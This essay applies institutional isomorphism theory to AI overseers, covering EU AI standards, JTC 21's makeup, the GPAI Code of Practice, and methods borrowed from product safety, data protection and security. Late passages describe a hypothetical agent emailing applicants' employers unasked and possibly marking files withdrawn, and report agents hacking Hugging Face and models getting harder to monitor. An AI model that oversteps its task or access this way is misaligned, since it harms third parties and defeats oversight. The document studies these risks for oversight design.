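# Institutional isomorphism in AI oversight: why overseers adopt the same frameworks and what they may all miss

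## Why organizations in the same field become alike, and who oversees AI

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in one field come to resemble each other because of pressure for legitimacy, not only because the common form works best. An organization has legitimacy when funders, courts, staff and the public accept it as a proper one of its kind. Sociologists developed the idea of institutional isomorphism in the 1970s and 1980s by studying schools, publishers, arts organizations and broadcasters. It has become relevant to advanced artificial intelligence because many overseers, the bodies that check AI developers and their systems, now use similar risk lists, thresholds and tests. Overseers include regulators, government institutes, standards bodies, auditors, outside evaluators and developers' own safety teams. Their agreement is good evidence for their methods if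 each found that the methods work, but much weaker evidence if each copied a respected overseer, in which case they may all be overlooking the same danger.

The theory of institutional isomorphism came from Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, two young academics at Yale around 1980 who had each studied a trade that was losing its variety. According to Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio had studied New England venues that once offered both minstrel shows and Shakespeare readings and later split into popular and elite houses. Powell had studied family publishing firms, which settled into a few standard types after large corporations bought them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked what makes organizations in general so similar. They thought the pressure now came mainly from the state and the professions. The usual explanation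 was that market competition pushes every firm toward the same efficient bureaucracy. They also saw a paradox in any established field: "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them." This happens because managers who want to improve their organizations all look for a respectable model to follow.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) had already given part of the explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They separated an organization's formal structure (its departments, job titles, written policies and programmes) from what its staff do each day, and argued that the structure gives the organization legitimacy. Most scholars had assumed that formal structures exist to coordinate work, but field studies kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. People come to take it for granted that a proper organization has, say, a personnel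 department or a safety programme, and they see one that lacks it as negligent. Adopting the accepted structure helps an organization justify itself to funders and courts, who then trust it, and so it gets the resources to survive, whether or not the structure improves its output.

In one of their examples, a company hires economists whose forecasts nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if the company's plans fail, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan called such accepted beliefs "myths", a slightly misleading term because a myth in this sense can be true. A safety department may well prevent accidents, but the company needs one whether or not it does.

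Meyer and Rowan expected this to matter most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. People cannot inspect a school's output the way a buyer inspects a car, so they judge the school by its certified teachers and approved curriculum. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that, as well as following the rules, powerful organizations try to get their own practices written into them. Carmakers, for example, helped shape the legal standards for a satisfactory car.

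### The three pressures

DiMaggio and Powell's contribution was an account of how accepted forms travel from one organization to the next. They described three routes.

Coercive isomorphism is likeness produced by law or by pressure from bodies on which an organization depends. A funder can exert this pressure without issuing an order. Harrison retells the case of WNET, the public television station in New York, which relied on government money that the Reagan administration had slashed. The station came under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington.

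Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organizations that are unsure what to do become alike by copying others they think are successful or legitimate. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of the field, describes Still and Strang's study of benchmarking at an elite bank. The bank chose which firms to imitate based on their prestige and whether it had hired executives from them, rather than on evidence of what worked.

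Normative isomorphism occurs when shared professional training, certificates and networks make organizations alike. People with the same education bring the same sense of good practice to whichever organization hires them. Their shared norms can also keep organizations from adopting a practice, so a whole field may neglect the same things. Jonsson found that mutual fund firms with a strong group of financial analysts were much slower than others to offer index funds, which ran against the analysts' professional norms.

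In practice the routes overlap. The consultants who advised WNET recommended a more top-down organization, and such consultants carried a few standard models from client to client, so the station faced more than one pressure at once. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years after the original paper, Powell (2023) listed objections he would now raise, including that coercive isomorphism sounds like "resource dependence", the older idea that organizations yield to whoever controls what they need.

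The 1983 paper turned the account into a dozen hypotheses, four of which matter most for AI. Organizations should become more alike as they depend more heavily on one source of resources, because that source can set terms for all of them. They should also become more alike when their goals are unclear or when there is technical uncertainty about which methods work, because organizations in either situation naturally copy others. The fourth hypothesis is that likeness grows as a field professionalizes. Powell's lecture adds two conditions that the whole argument needs. Competition must not be so fierce that performance alone decides who survives, since selection would then explain the likeness. The field must also have some structure before the pressures can work through it.

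Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a meta-study by Heugens and Lander, which found that all three pressures do make organizations more alike. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson also point out that most researchers have assumed that organizations in a field grow alike without checking, and that there is no settled way to measure likeness. In one counterexample, Kraatz and Zajac found that American colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured, because the colleges were competing for students and needed to stand out. Isomorphism is a tendency, so a claim that it is happening in a particular field needs evidence from that field.

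### Decoupling

An accepted form may be expensive, useless for the work, or at odds with another accepted form, but an organization that refuses it loses legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often escape this dilemma by decoupling, which means adopting a formal structure or policy without changing actual practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of Swedish Rail, which formally carried out a radical reform. Its managers expected near chaos, but the trains ran and the operational supervisors worked almost exactly as before.

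Decoupling works only while nobody looks closely. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations that decouple to avoid inspection and to describe their goals in terms that are easy to satisfy. A hospital, for example, may promise to treat patients but say little about curing them. An AI overseer could do the same by reporting how many tests it ran. Meyer and Rowan also expected outside bodies to cooperate. Accreditors, boards and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because trust is more comfortable than disruptive inspection. But Marquis and Qian, in another study from the same review, found companies reluctant to decouple when their ties to the government meant that it might monitor them.

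Organizations can therefore look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. Two regulators with identical written criteria may run quite different checks, so comparing their documents could exaggerate how much they have in common.

### Other reasons for likeness

Competition, independent discovery and deliberate coordination can also make organizations alike, so similarity alone does not prove isomorphism. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

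If competition is making organizations alike, those with a different form should lose customers or money, or close, because they perform worse. This is not very plausible for public regulators, since governments do not usually close a regulator because a foreign one gets better results. It is more plausible for audit and evaluation firms, which compete for clients. But if clients pick the auditor with the most familiar certificate, they are rewarding legitimacy rather than performance, and the resulting similarity would be institutional isomorphism.

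The most serious alternative to copying is independent discovery. Overseers face the same AI systems, and several may arrive at the same method because it is a good one. If so, evidence that the method works should appear before it spreads or soon after. Overseers with little contact should reach it separately, describe it in their own words, differ in the details, and drop it when it fails. If they copied it, they should share wording, and the order of adoption should follow prestige and personal contacts. The strongest sign of copying is shared details that nobody has a reason for, including shared mistakes, because overseers working separately would probably not arrive at the same ones.

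What an organization does after adopting a practice is better evidence of its motives than when it adopted the practice. In an early study, Tolbert and Zucker argued that the first organizations to adopt a practice do so for efficiency and later ones for legitimacy. Kennedy and Fiss challenged this in 2009 with a study that found both early and late adopters expected both kinds of gain. Westphal and Zajac looked at long-term pay plans for chief executives and found that late adopters were less likely than early ones to put the plans into effect, which is hard to explain if they adopted them for their usefulness.

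In deliberate coordination, organizations agree to be alike because a common rule has value in itself. A developer that sells in many countries would rather fill in one safety report than five, and overseers can compare results only if they measure the same thing. The evidence for coordination should include an agreement, or a negotiation in which the parties gave reasons and made concessions. The parties should also have been willing to accept a different common rule if everyone else did, and they must have been free to refuse. If one party controls the money or the market and the rest comply for that reason, the pressure is coercive even when the document describes it as cooperation. The border between coordination and other pressures is blurry. In his lecture, Powell names "convening", meaning setting the agenda, as a further mechanism that he and DiMaggio might have included. An international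 summit can be a negotiation for the governments that draft its text and a model to imitate for those that arrive later.

These explanations can all be partly true of one practice, so they have to be compared separately for each practice. A test may work and also spread by imitation, and copying a good test is sensible because it saves the work of inventing another. The comparison is harder for AI because the harms that worry overseers most have not happened, which leaves little evidence that any method prevents them. This makes it hard to show that overseers discovered a method independently, but it does not by itself show that they copied it.

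### The overseers of AI in late 2026

The field to which all this applies is small enough to list.

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that began as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its counterpart in the United States.
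- California, New York and Illinois have passed state laws that set duties for developers of the most advanced models.
- Standards bodies, among them the international ISO and IEC and the European CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards for AI.
- Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.
- Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frontier safety frameworks, policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them.

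DiMaggio and Powell's conditions fit this group fairly well. Overseers depend on a handful of developers for access to the most advanced models, and the public ones depend on their governments for money. Technical uncertainty is severe, because when a model passes every test, it may be safe or the tests may be poor. "Safe" and "trustworthy" are unclear goals until somebody turns them into criteria. Professionalization is the weakest fit, because AI evaluation has no licence or standard degree like those in medicine or accounting. However, a small pool of specialists moves between companies, institutes and evaluators, and networks of this sort spread norms. The field is also young, with most of its present structure dating from 2023 or later, so it may only partly meet Powell's condition that a field should already be well structured.

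Similarity among overseers is more worrying than similarity among publishers because overseers that all use the same criteria may share a blind spot, a risk that none of them looks for or that all of them assess wrongly. A shared blind spot is harder to catch than one overseer's error. If an institute tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen and its staff misread the results, a second overseer that reruns the test has a good chance of catching the mistake. But if the test itself leaves out one way of making the pathogen, and every overseer uses that test, competent staff can run it five times and be falsely reassured each time.

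Under that definition, a danger is a shared blind spot only if some other reasonable set of criteria would have led an overseer to look for it. A danger that nobody could have foreseen does not count, however many overseers miss it. Shared criteria are not always harmful. When many people use the same test, many people can correct it, so sharing it may make mistakes by individual overseers rarer. But sharing a test does not help overseers catch what it leaves out. A second overseer adds protection against those dangers only to the extent that its omissions differ from the first's.

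## European standards that carry legal weight

Coercive pressure is easiest to see in the European Union, where technical standards written by private bodies can shift the burden of proof between companies and regulators. These harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal in support of an EU law. Companies don't have to follow them. But if a company follows one, authorities must presume under Article 40 of the AI Act that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. Lawyers call this rule the presumption of conformity.

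The AI standards now being prepared cover high-risk systems, a category in the Act that includes systems used for hiring and credit scoring and the safety components of certain products. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and no standard covers those yet.

### From request to legal effect

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends the standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements it wants covered. It sent the request for AI in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, then drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe, five of them from the AI Office unit that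 supervises the Act. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through the national standards bodies, and then normally to a formal vote of those bodies. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes the reference in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity arises only upon that publication.

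The Commission assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. These criteria come from product law and favour what an outsider can measure, so a harm that nobody can yet test for reproducibly will be hard to write into a standard that meets them. In February 2025 a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

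A voluntary standard is hard to refuse because following it gives a company an advantage in a dispute. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the presumption of conformity puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity". Suppose two companies sell hiring software. One follows a cited standard on accuracy, so an authority that doubts the software has to show where it falls short of the law. The other has devised its own tests and must argue from the Act's general wording that they show an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Even if its tests are better, it has to pay to make that argument and cannot know in advance whether the authority will agree.

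### The first cited standard

The first standard to complete this route was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported that companies applying the standard gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires a provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to keep written procedures on matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. The standard is for providers in any sector, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

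The presumption stops at Article 17. A company can follow EN 18286 to the letter and gain no presumption that its product is accurate, secure or open to human control. Those questions belong to the other nine subjects the Commission asked for, none of which had a cited standard when EN 18286 took effect:

- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
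- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented the standard as part of a broader suite for high-risk systems, so the gap may be temporary. For now, the only available presumption of conformity concerns how a company organizes itself. This is formal structure in Meyer and Rowan's sense, which organizations find easiest to decouple from daily practice. This focus also fits poorly with the Commission's own criterion that requirements should concern the product rather than the company.

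The text of these standards is likely to spread beyond the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and older product laws, and to base them on the AI standards already cited. It also lets machinery makers rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own. An omission in an early AI standard could therefore pass into the later ones unless somebody notices it.

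### Why the international standard was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023, already offered a respectable model, and European policy is to prefer international standards where they fit. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt its whole text, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for CENELEC and IEC. JTC 21 also works alongside the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

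The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it found that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company judges against its own objectives and which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to other people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company could manage its ISO risks very well and still ignore an applicant whom its software wrongly rejects, provided the rejection did not threaten the company's objectives.

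This episode counts against simple imitation. The Commission was short of time and could have copied a prestigious text, but it rejected that text and gave a substantive reason. The decision burdens companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the certificate gives them no presumption of conformity.

Europe may adopt other international texts more easily. 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian press report, relays a claim that China's market regulator made at a press conference on 24 November 2026. The regulator said the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for machine learning, developed under Chinese leadership, and would use it in assessing conformity. If so, the standard reached Europe by the route the agreements provide. But it would gain legal weight only if it were cited in the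 Official Journal, which is a separate step from adoption as a European standard.

### Late drafts and postponed duties

The standards were late, so both the standards bodies and the legislators changed their plans. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then circulate them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the enquiry's comments in the next version.

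This saves months, but it weakens the one stage at which outsiders can correct a draft. If a hospital points out during the enquiry that a draft omits a way in which diagnostic software fails, the shortened procedure allows the first edition to appear without the correction. Once that edition is cited, every company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC defends the change by saying that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that it consulted the bodies representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment before deciding.

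Legislators also used the Omnibus to postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, which give the law's reasons, the European Union cites the delayed standards, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. These may not be the whole motive, since industry had other grounds for wanting more time. Still, by citing the delayed standards as a reason to postpone the law, Parliament and the member states accepted that many companies would not manage without them.

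The original timetable was probably unrealistic. JTC 21 took a little over three years from the first request to its first published standard, while a European standard takes around six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The bulletin also reports that on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years and allowing more use of alternative technical specifications. The AI Act already provides for one such alternative, "common specifications" that the Commission writes itself. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

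### Who writes the standards

When a single committee writes the standard that everyone follows, everyone inherits whatever its members leave out. The members also make choices that are not purely technical. The European Ombudsman pointed out in the September 2025 letter opening her inquiry that CEN and CENELEC would have to use their discretion to decide what level of safety and fundamental-rights protection is appropriate.

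The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy and had tried to identify whom JTC 21's members work for. Euronews (2025) reported that the group counted four members each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon, with civil society making up 9% of the membership. The committee's list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so anyone counting employers has to trace the names one by one. Even then, knowing a consultant's employer does not identify the client. The complaint asked the Commission to make consultants disclose whom they represent.

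The European Commission replied that it holds no official figures on affiliation. It pointed to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025, which showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the task group received 146 responses from members and observers. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads the task group.

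The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission's majority combines civil society with three other groups. "Independents" may also include people who work for industry clients. The questionnaire covered only people who chose to answer, and they classified themselves. Neither set of figures measures who drafts and who keeps attending meetings over several years, which probably matters more than membership.

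Some of the evidence on that point supports the Commission. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental body ECOS seems mostly to observe. EU grants pay for much of this work, but the Commission concedes that such organizations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

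The Commission also argues that large companies belong on the committee because the work needs their technical knowledge and they will be the main users of the standards. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair argument against the ban, but it hardly applies to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody.

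In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented wide sharing of member lists and minutes, and that anyone interested could ask to join through a national body. When the group formally requested JTC 21 documents, the Commission answered that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet five officials in its AI Office unit can open the committee's folders on the standards bodies' online platform. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling that the public must have access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts and minutes.

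The Court has not settled that question, as the European Ombudsman noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The inquiry led to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, in which the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organizations that write the standards. Her requests do not bind the Commission. This matters for shared blind spots because, without minutes, nobody outside JTC 21 can tell whether the committee considered a risk and left it out or never thought of it.

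### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, and the Commission's standardisation request will not produce one because it covers only high-risk systems. They can instead follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text endorsed by the Commission that includes a list of risks to assess. Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, a developer may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that does not rely on the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

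Signing a code of practice carries less legal weight than following a cited standard. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the code as an accepted way to show compliance, but the burden of proof does not shift to the Commission.

An implementing act giving the Code "general validity" across the EU could have strengthened it. A complainant wanted the Commission to adopt one, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* records that in February 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain how it would decide. In July the Omnibus removed the power to adopt such an act.

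A developer can therefore decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. But a developer that declines still has to satisfy the same regulator, whose staff will probably compare its alternative with the Code, since the Code is the most detailed account of compliance they have endorsed. This pushes developers toward the same framework, though less strongly than a cited standard does.

### Who can depart, and at what cost

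No company has yet had to choose between EN 18286 and its own method under a binding deadline, because the duty the standard covers will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. There is therefore no evidence that the standard has made companies' quality systems alike. The argument that it coerces companies into adopting similar systems rests on incentives, which differ between companies.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own compliance whether or not it follows a standard. A provider that departs from the standard loses legal certainty, but a large company with good lawyers can manage without it. A provider of biometric systems has a stronger reason to follow the standard. Under Article 43 it can rely on its own check only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor.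 Some product laws similarly let manufacturers avoid an external inspection by applying voluntary standards, and the Omnibus preserves this option for products that contain high-risk AI.

Small companies are least able to defend a method of their own, so they will presumably follow the standard most closely. The Omnibus gives them some relief by letting all small and medium-sized firms meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, an option previously open only to the very smallest.

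Large companies with experts on JTC 21 exert this pressure and also face it, because they help write the rule that will later bind them and their competitors, much as carmakers did in Meyer and Rowan's example. For them the process looks more like coordination, whereas a small firm that never attended a meeting must follow a rule it had no part in writing.

Overseers have the least freedom, because a national authority must apply the presumption even though companies may choose not to follow a cited standard. If the authority's staff think the standard misses a danger, they must prove in each case that a product breaks the law despite following it. Their government, or the European Parliament, can instead lodge a formal objection to the standard. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

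## Methods taken from product safety, data protection and information security

The committee that drafts Europe's AI standards took much of its approach from older safety work. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft it sent out for public enquiry, is openly based on established principles of product safety. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

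Here overseers imitate other fields rather than their own. Each method was developed in response to accidents in its original field, so it carries assumptions about what can go wrong. Those assumptions are easy to overlook because they usually hold in that field.

### Product safety and intended purpose

In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge describe the AI Act as product legislation with a "dual soul", a phrase they take from Almada and De Gregorio, because it also aims to protect fundamental rights and democracy. The Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, which the EU adopted in 2008 as a common system for selling products. Under product safety law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, looks for hazards in that use and in foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and only then sells the product. This works well for a ladder, because its purpose is obvious, its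 hazards are known from long experience, and it doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the same approach to AI. The AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. For these uses, the Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the description covers no listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under this part of the Act. If it does cover one, some systems doing only minor tasks can still claim an exemption. The provider makes this judgement itself before the system goes on sale, and national authorities supervise it.

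Regulating by purpose makes sense because the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or pick suspects out of a crowd, and it would be wasteful to apply the checks needed for police use to photo sorting. The weakness is that a provider could leave the sensitive use out of its description. The European Commission's draft therefore treats high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar, since many general-purpose providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

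A general-purpose model that changes after release is a harder case. Suppose a company launches an assistant in January 2028 and rules out hiring as a use in everything it publishes about the assistant. The assistant is not classified as high-risk. In March the company installs a stronger model, and in May it lets the assistant send email and operate other programs. The stated purpose and the classification stay the same, although the assistant can now do things that nobody assessed in January.

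If a small firm then uses the assistant to rank job applicants, it has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act. It is fair to hold the firm responsible for a use it chose, but the firm would have to document and test a model whose training it never saw and which the developer may replace the following month.

The Act does provide for later changes. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can legally become its provider. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. These rules need a clear line between one version and the next. Engineers can draw that line for a lift, but this is much harder for a system whose behaviour shifts whenever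 the developer retrains the model, edits its standing instructions or connects a new tool.

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI by risk. The Council and Parliament noticed part of the problem and later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the resulting law as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The added chapter covers some of what the purpose test leaves out, but its duties fall on the model's developer, so the small firm still knows only what the developer chooses or is obliged to tell it.

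### Data protection and the impact assessment

Data protection law contributed the impact assessment, a document in which an organization works out in advance whom its plans might harm. The idea is older than data protection, and Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* traces it to the mid-twentieth-century United States, where political bodies assessed how particular technologies would affect the environment.

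The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for assessing the risks. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template*, a controller whose plans are likely to create a high risk must describe the processing in writing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the measures that will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

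Article 27 of the AI Act adapts this model into a fundamental rights impact assessment. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, must carry out this assessment. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups may suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if that harm occurs. The assessment covers all fundamental rights, whereas the GDPR assessment covers only risks from the use of personal data. If a deployer has already written a GDPR assessment, the new one complements it.

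Article 27 requires a deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of its results, but it leaves out data protection law's requirement to consult the regulator first if the risk remains high. Agenda Digitale describes this as a self-assessment without mandatory outside control.

The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for these assessments with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). Deployers will have to use the final version, and an online tool will help them fill it in. In data protection, by contrast, many national authorities published their own guides and templates, and when their joint board, the EDPB, issued a common template in 2026, it left controllers free to use another method. Having a single compulsory form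 from the start will make assessments under the AI Act easier to compare, but a question missing from the form will probably be missing from most of the assessments too.

The method depends on the writer being able to foresee who will be affected. It is reasonable to expect this of a shop with a customer database, because it knows whose data it holds and what it plans to do with them. A hospital that buys an AI system from one company, built on a model from another, knows much less. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) call this the problem of many hands, and note that the usual roles in AI development are a poor match for the parties the GDPR holds responsible.

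Consulting the people affected would help, since they may think of harms that the deployer doesn't. The Spanish consumer federation CECU called for this in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), and criticised the limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards of the duty to write an assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to write an assessment.

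### Information security and the attacker

AI oversight borrowed a management system and a set of practices for finding flaws from information security. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known management standard, an organization decides which parts of its work to cover, identifies threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and chooses controls from the standard's catalogue or elsewhere. An independent auditor checks these arrangements and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly visits in between. The certificate confirms that the organization manages security systematically, but attackers can still break in. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has the same basic structure, so a company that holds one certificate can reuse much of the paperwork for the other.

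Security specialists also look for flaws directly through red-teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to break in. Researchers who find a weakness usually report it privately to the vendor, which fixes it before anyone publishes the details. Vendors use severity levels to decide which weaknesses to fix first. AI developers have adopted all these practices, and some pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

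Information security methods suit jailbreaks well, because a jailbreak involves an attacker, a malicious input and a safeguard that failed. They work less well when there is no attacker. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which many security teams use to rate flaws from 0 to 10, starts with the attacker's position, which can be over the network, nearby, on the machine itself or physically present. It has no option for cases without an attacker. Repair is also a problem, because an ordinary flaw usually sits in code that a programmer can correct, whereas a model's unwanted behaviour may have no such location, and retraining the model may change other behaviour as well.

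The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 covers careless and disloyal employees as well as outsiders. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, and an organization could treat it as an unpredictable employee. But most controls for employees rely on training, contracts and the threat of dismissal, which do little to restrain software.

### One agent under three methods

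Suppose that in 2028 a city housing office uses an agent to prepare applications for rent support. The agent can read the files and send email, which it needs to acknowledge applications. It is instructed to get incomplete files ready for a decision. Many files lack proof of income, so the agent emails the applicants' employers to ask for payslips, though nobody told it to. Several hundred employers learn which of their staff have applied for public assistance, and some of those employees suffer at work as a result.

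Under product safety, the system is high-risk because it helps decide who receives a public benefit. The provider's file records that purpose, hazards such as wrongful refusals and biased assessments, and the results of its tests. The file includes letters to employers only if somebody at the provider thought of them. The letters fall outside the intended purpose, but they are not misuse, because the housing staff used the agent as instructed. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. By that definition, the agent's performance may even have improved, because more files were complete. But the draft also requires providers to collect information after a system goes on sale, so the provider should add the hazard to its file once people complain.

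The housing office is a public body, so it also writes a rights assessment. The assessment lists the applicants and their families, the risk that the system treats some of them unfairly, and a complaints procedure. For human oversight, it records that a caseworker approves every decision. But an email asking for a payslip is not a decision on an application, so no caseworker sees it. The assessment omits employers because they have no part in the process the office planned.

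The security records show an authorised account sending ordinary messages, with no intruder and no flaw to report or score. After the complaints, a well-run office would log a leak of personal data, as it would if a clerk had written the letters. Yet information security also offers the best chance of preventing the harm, because one of its standard rules is to give each account only the access it needs. If the office had let the agent write only to applicants, the messages to employers would have failed to send, even if nobody had predicted them.

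That restriction would not change what the agent does when it gets stuck. Next time it might mark incomplete applications as withdrawn, which would also clear the backlog. After the first incident, the office would have records of the emails under all three methods, but nothing in the forms would prompt it to record the agent's general tendency to take steps that nobody requested. An overseer could look for that tendency by giving the agent impossible tasks in a simulated office and watching what it does. This is a shared blind spot for overseers who rely on the three methods alone, because a reasonable alternative method would find the danger.

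The housing office example is invented, but AI agents have already done worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The usual security assumption of an outside attacker held for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI the attack came from its own system. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and how they changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which an overseer using any of the three methods would not have been led to ask.

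### The case for borrowing

Companies and authorities have used the borrowed methods for years and know many of their weaknesses. A method invented for AI would also have omissions, but no record by which to judge them. Borrowing also saves time, because auditors, data protection officers and security testers already exist and can start work at once. Speed matters, since the European standards were late even with product safety as a starting point. Public authorities are less likely than companies to have the staff these methods need, however. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) urged governments to give the authorities overseeing AI enough money, staff and technical support.

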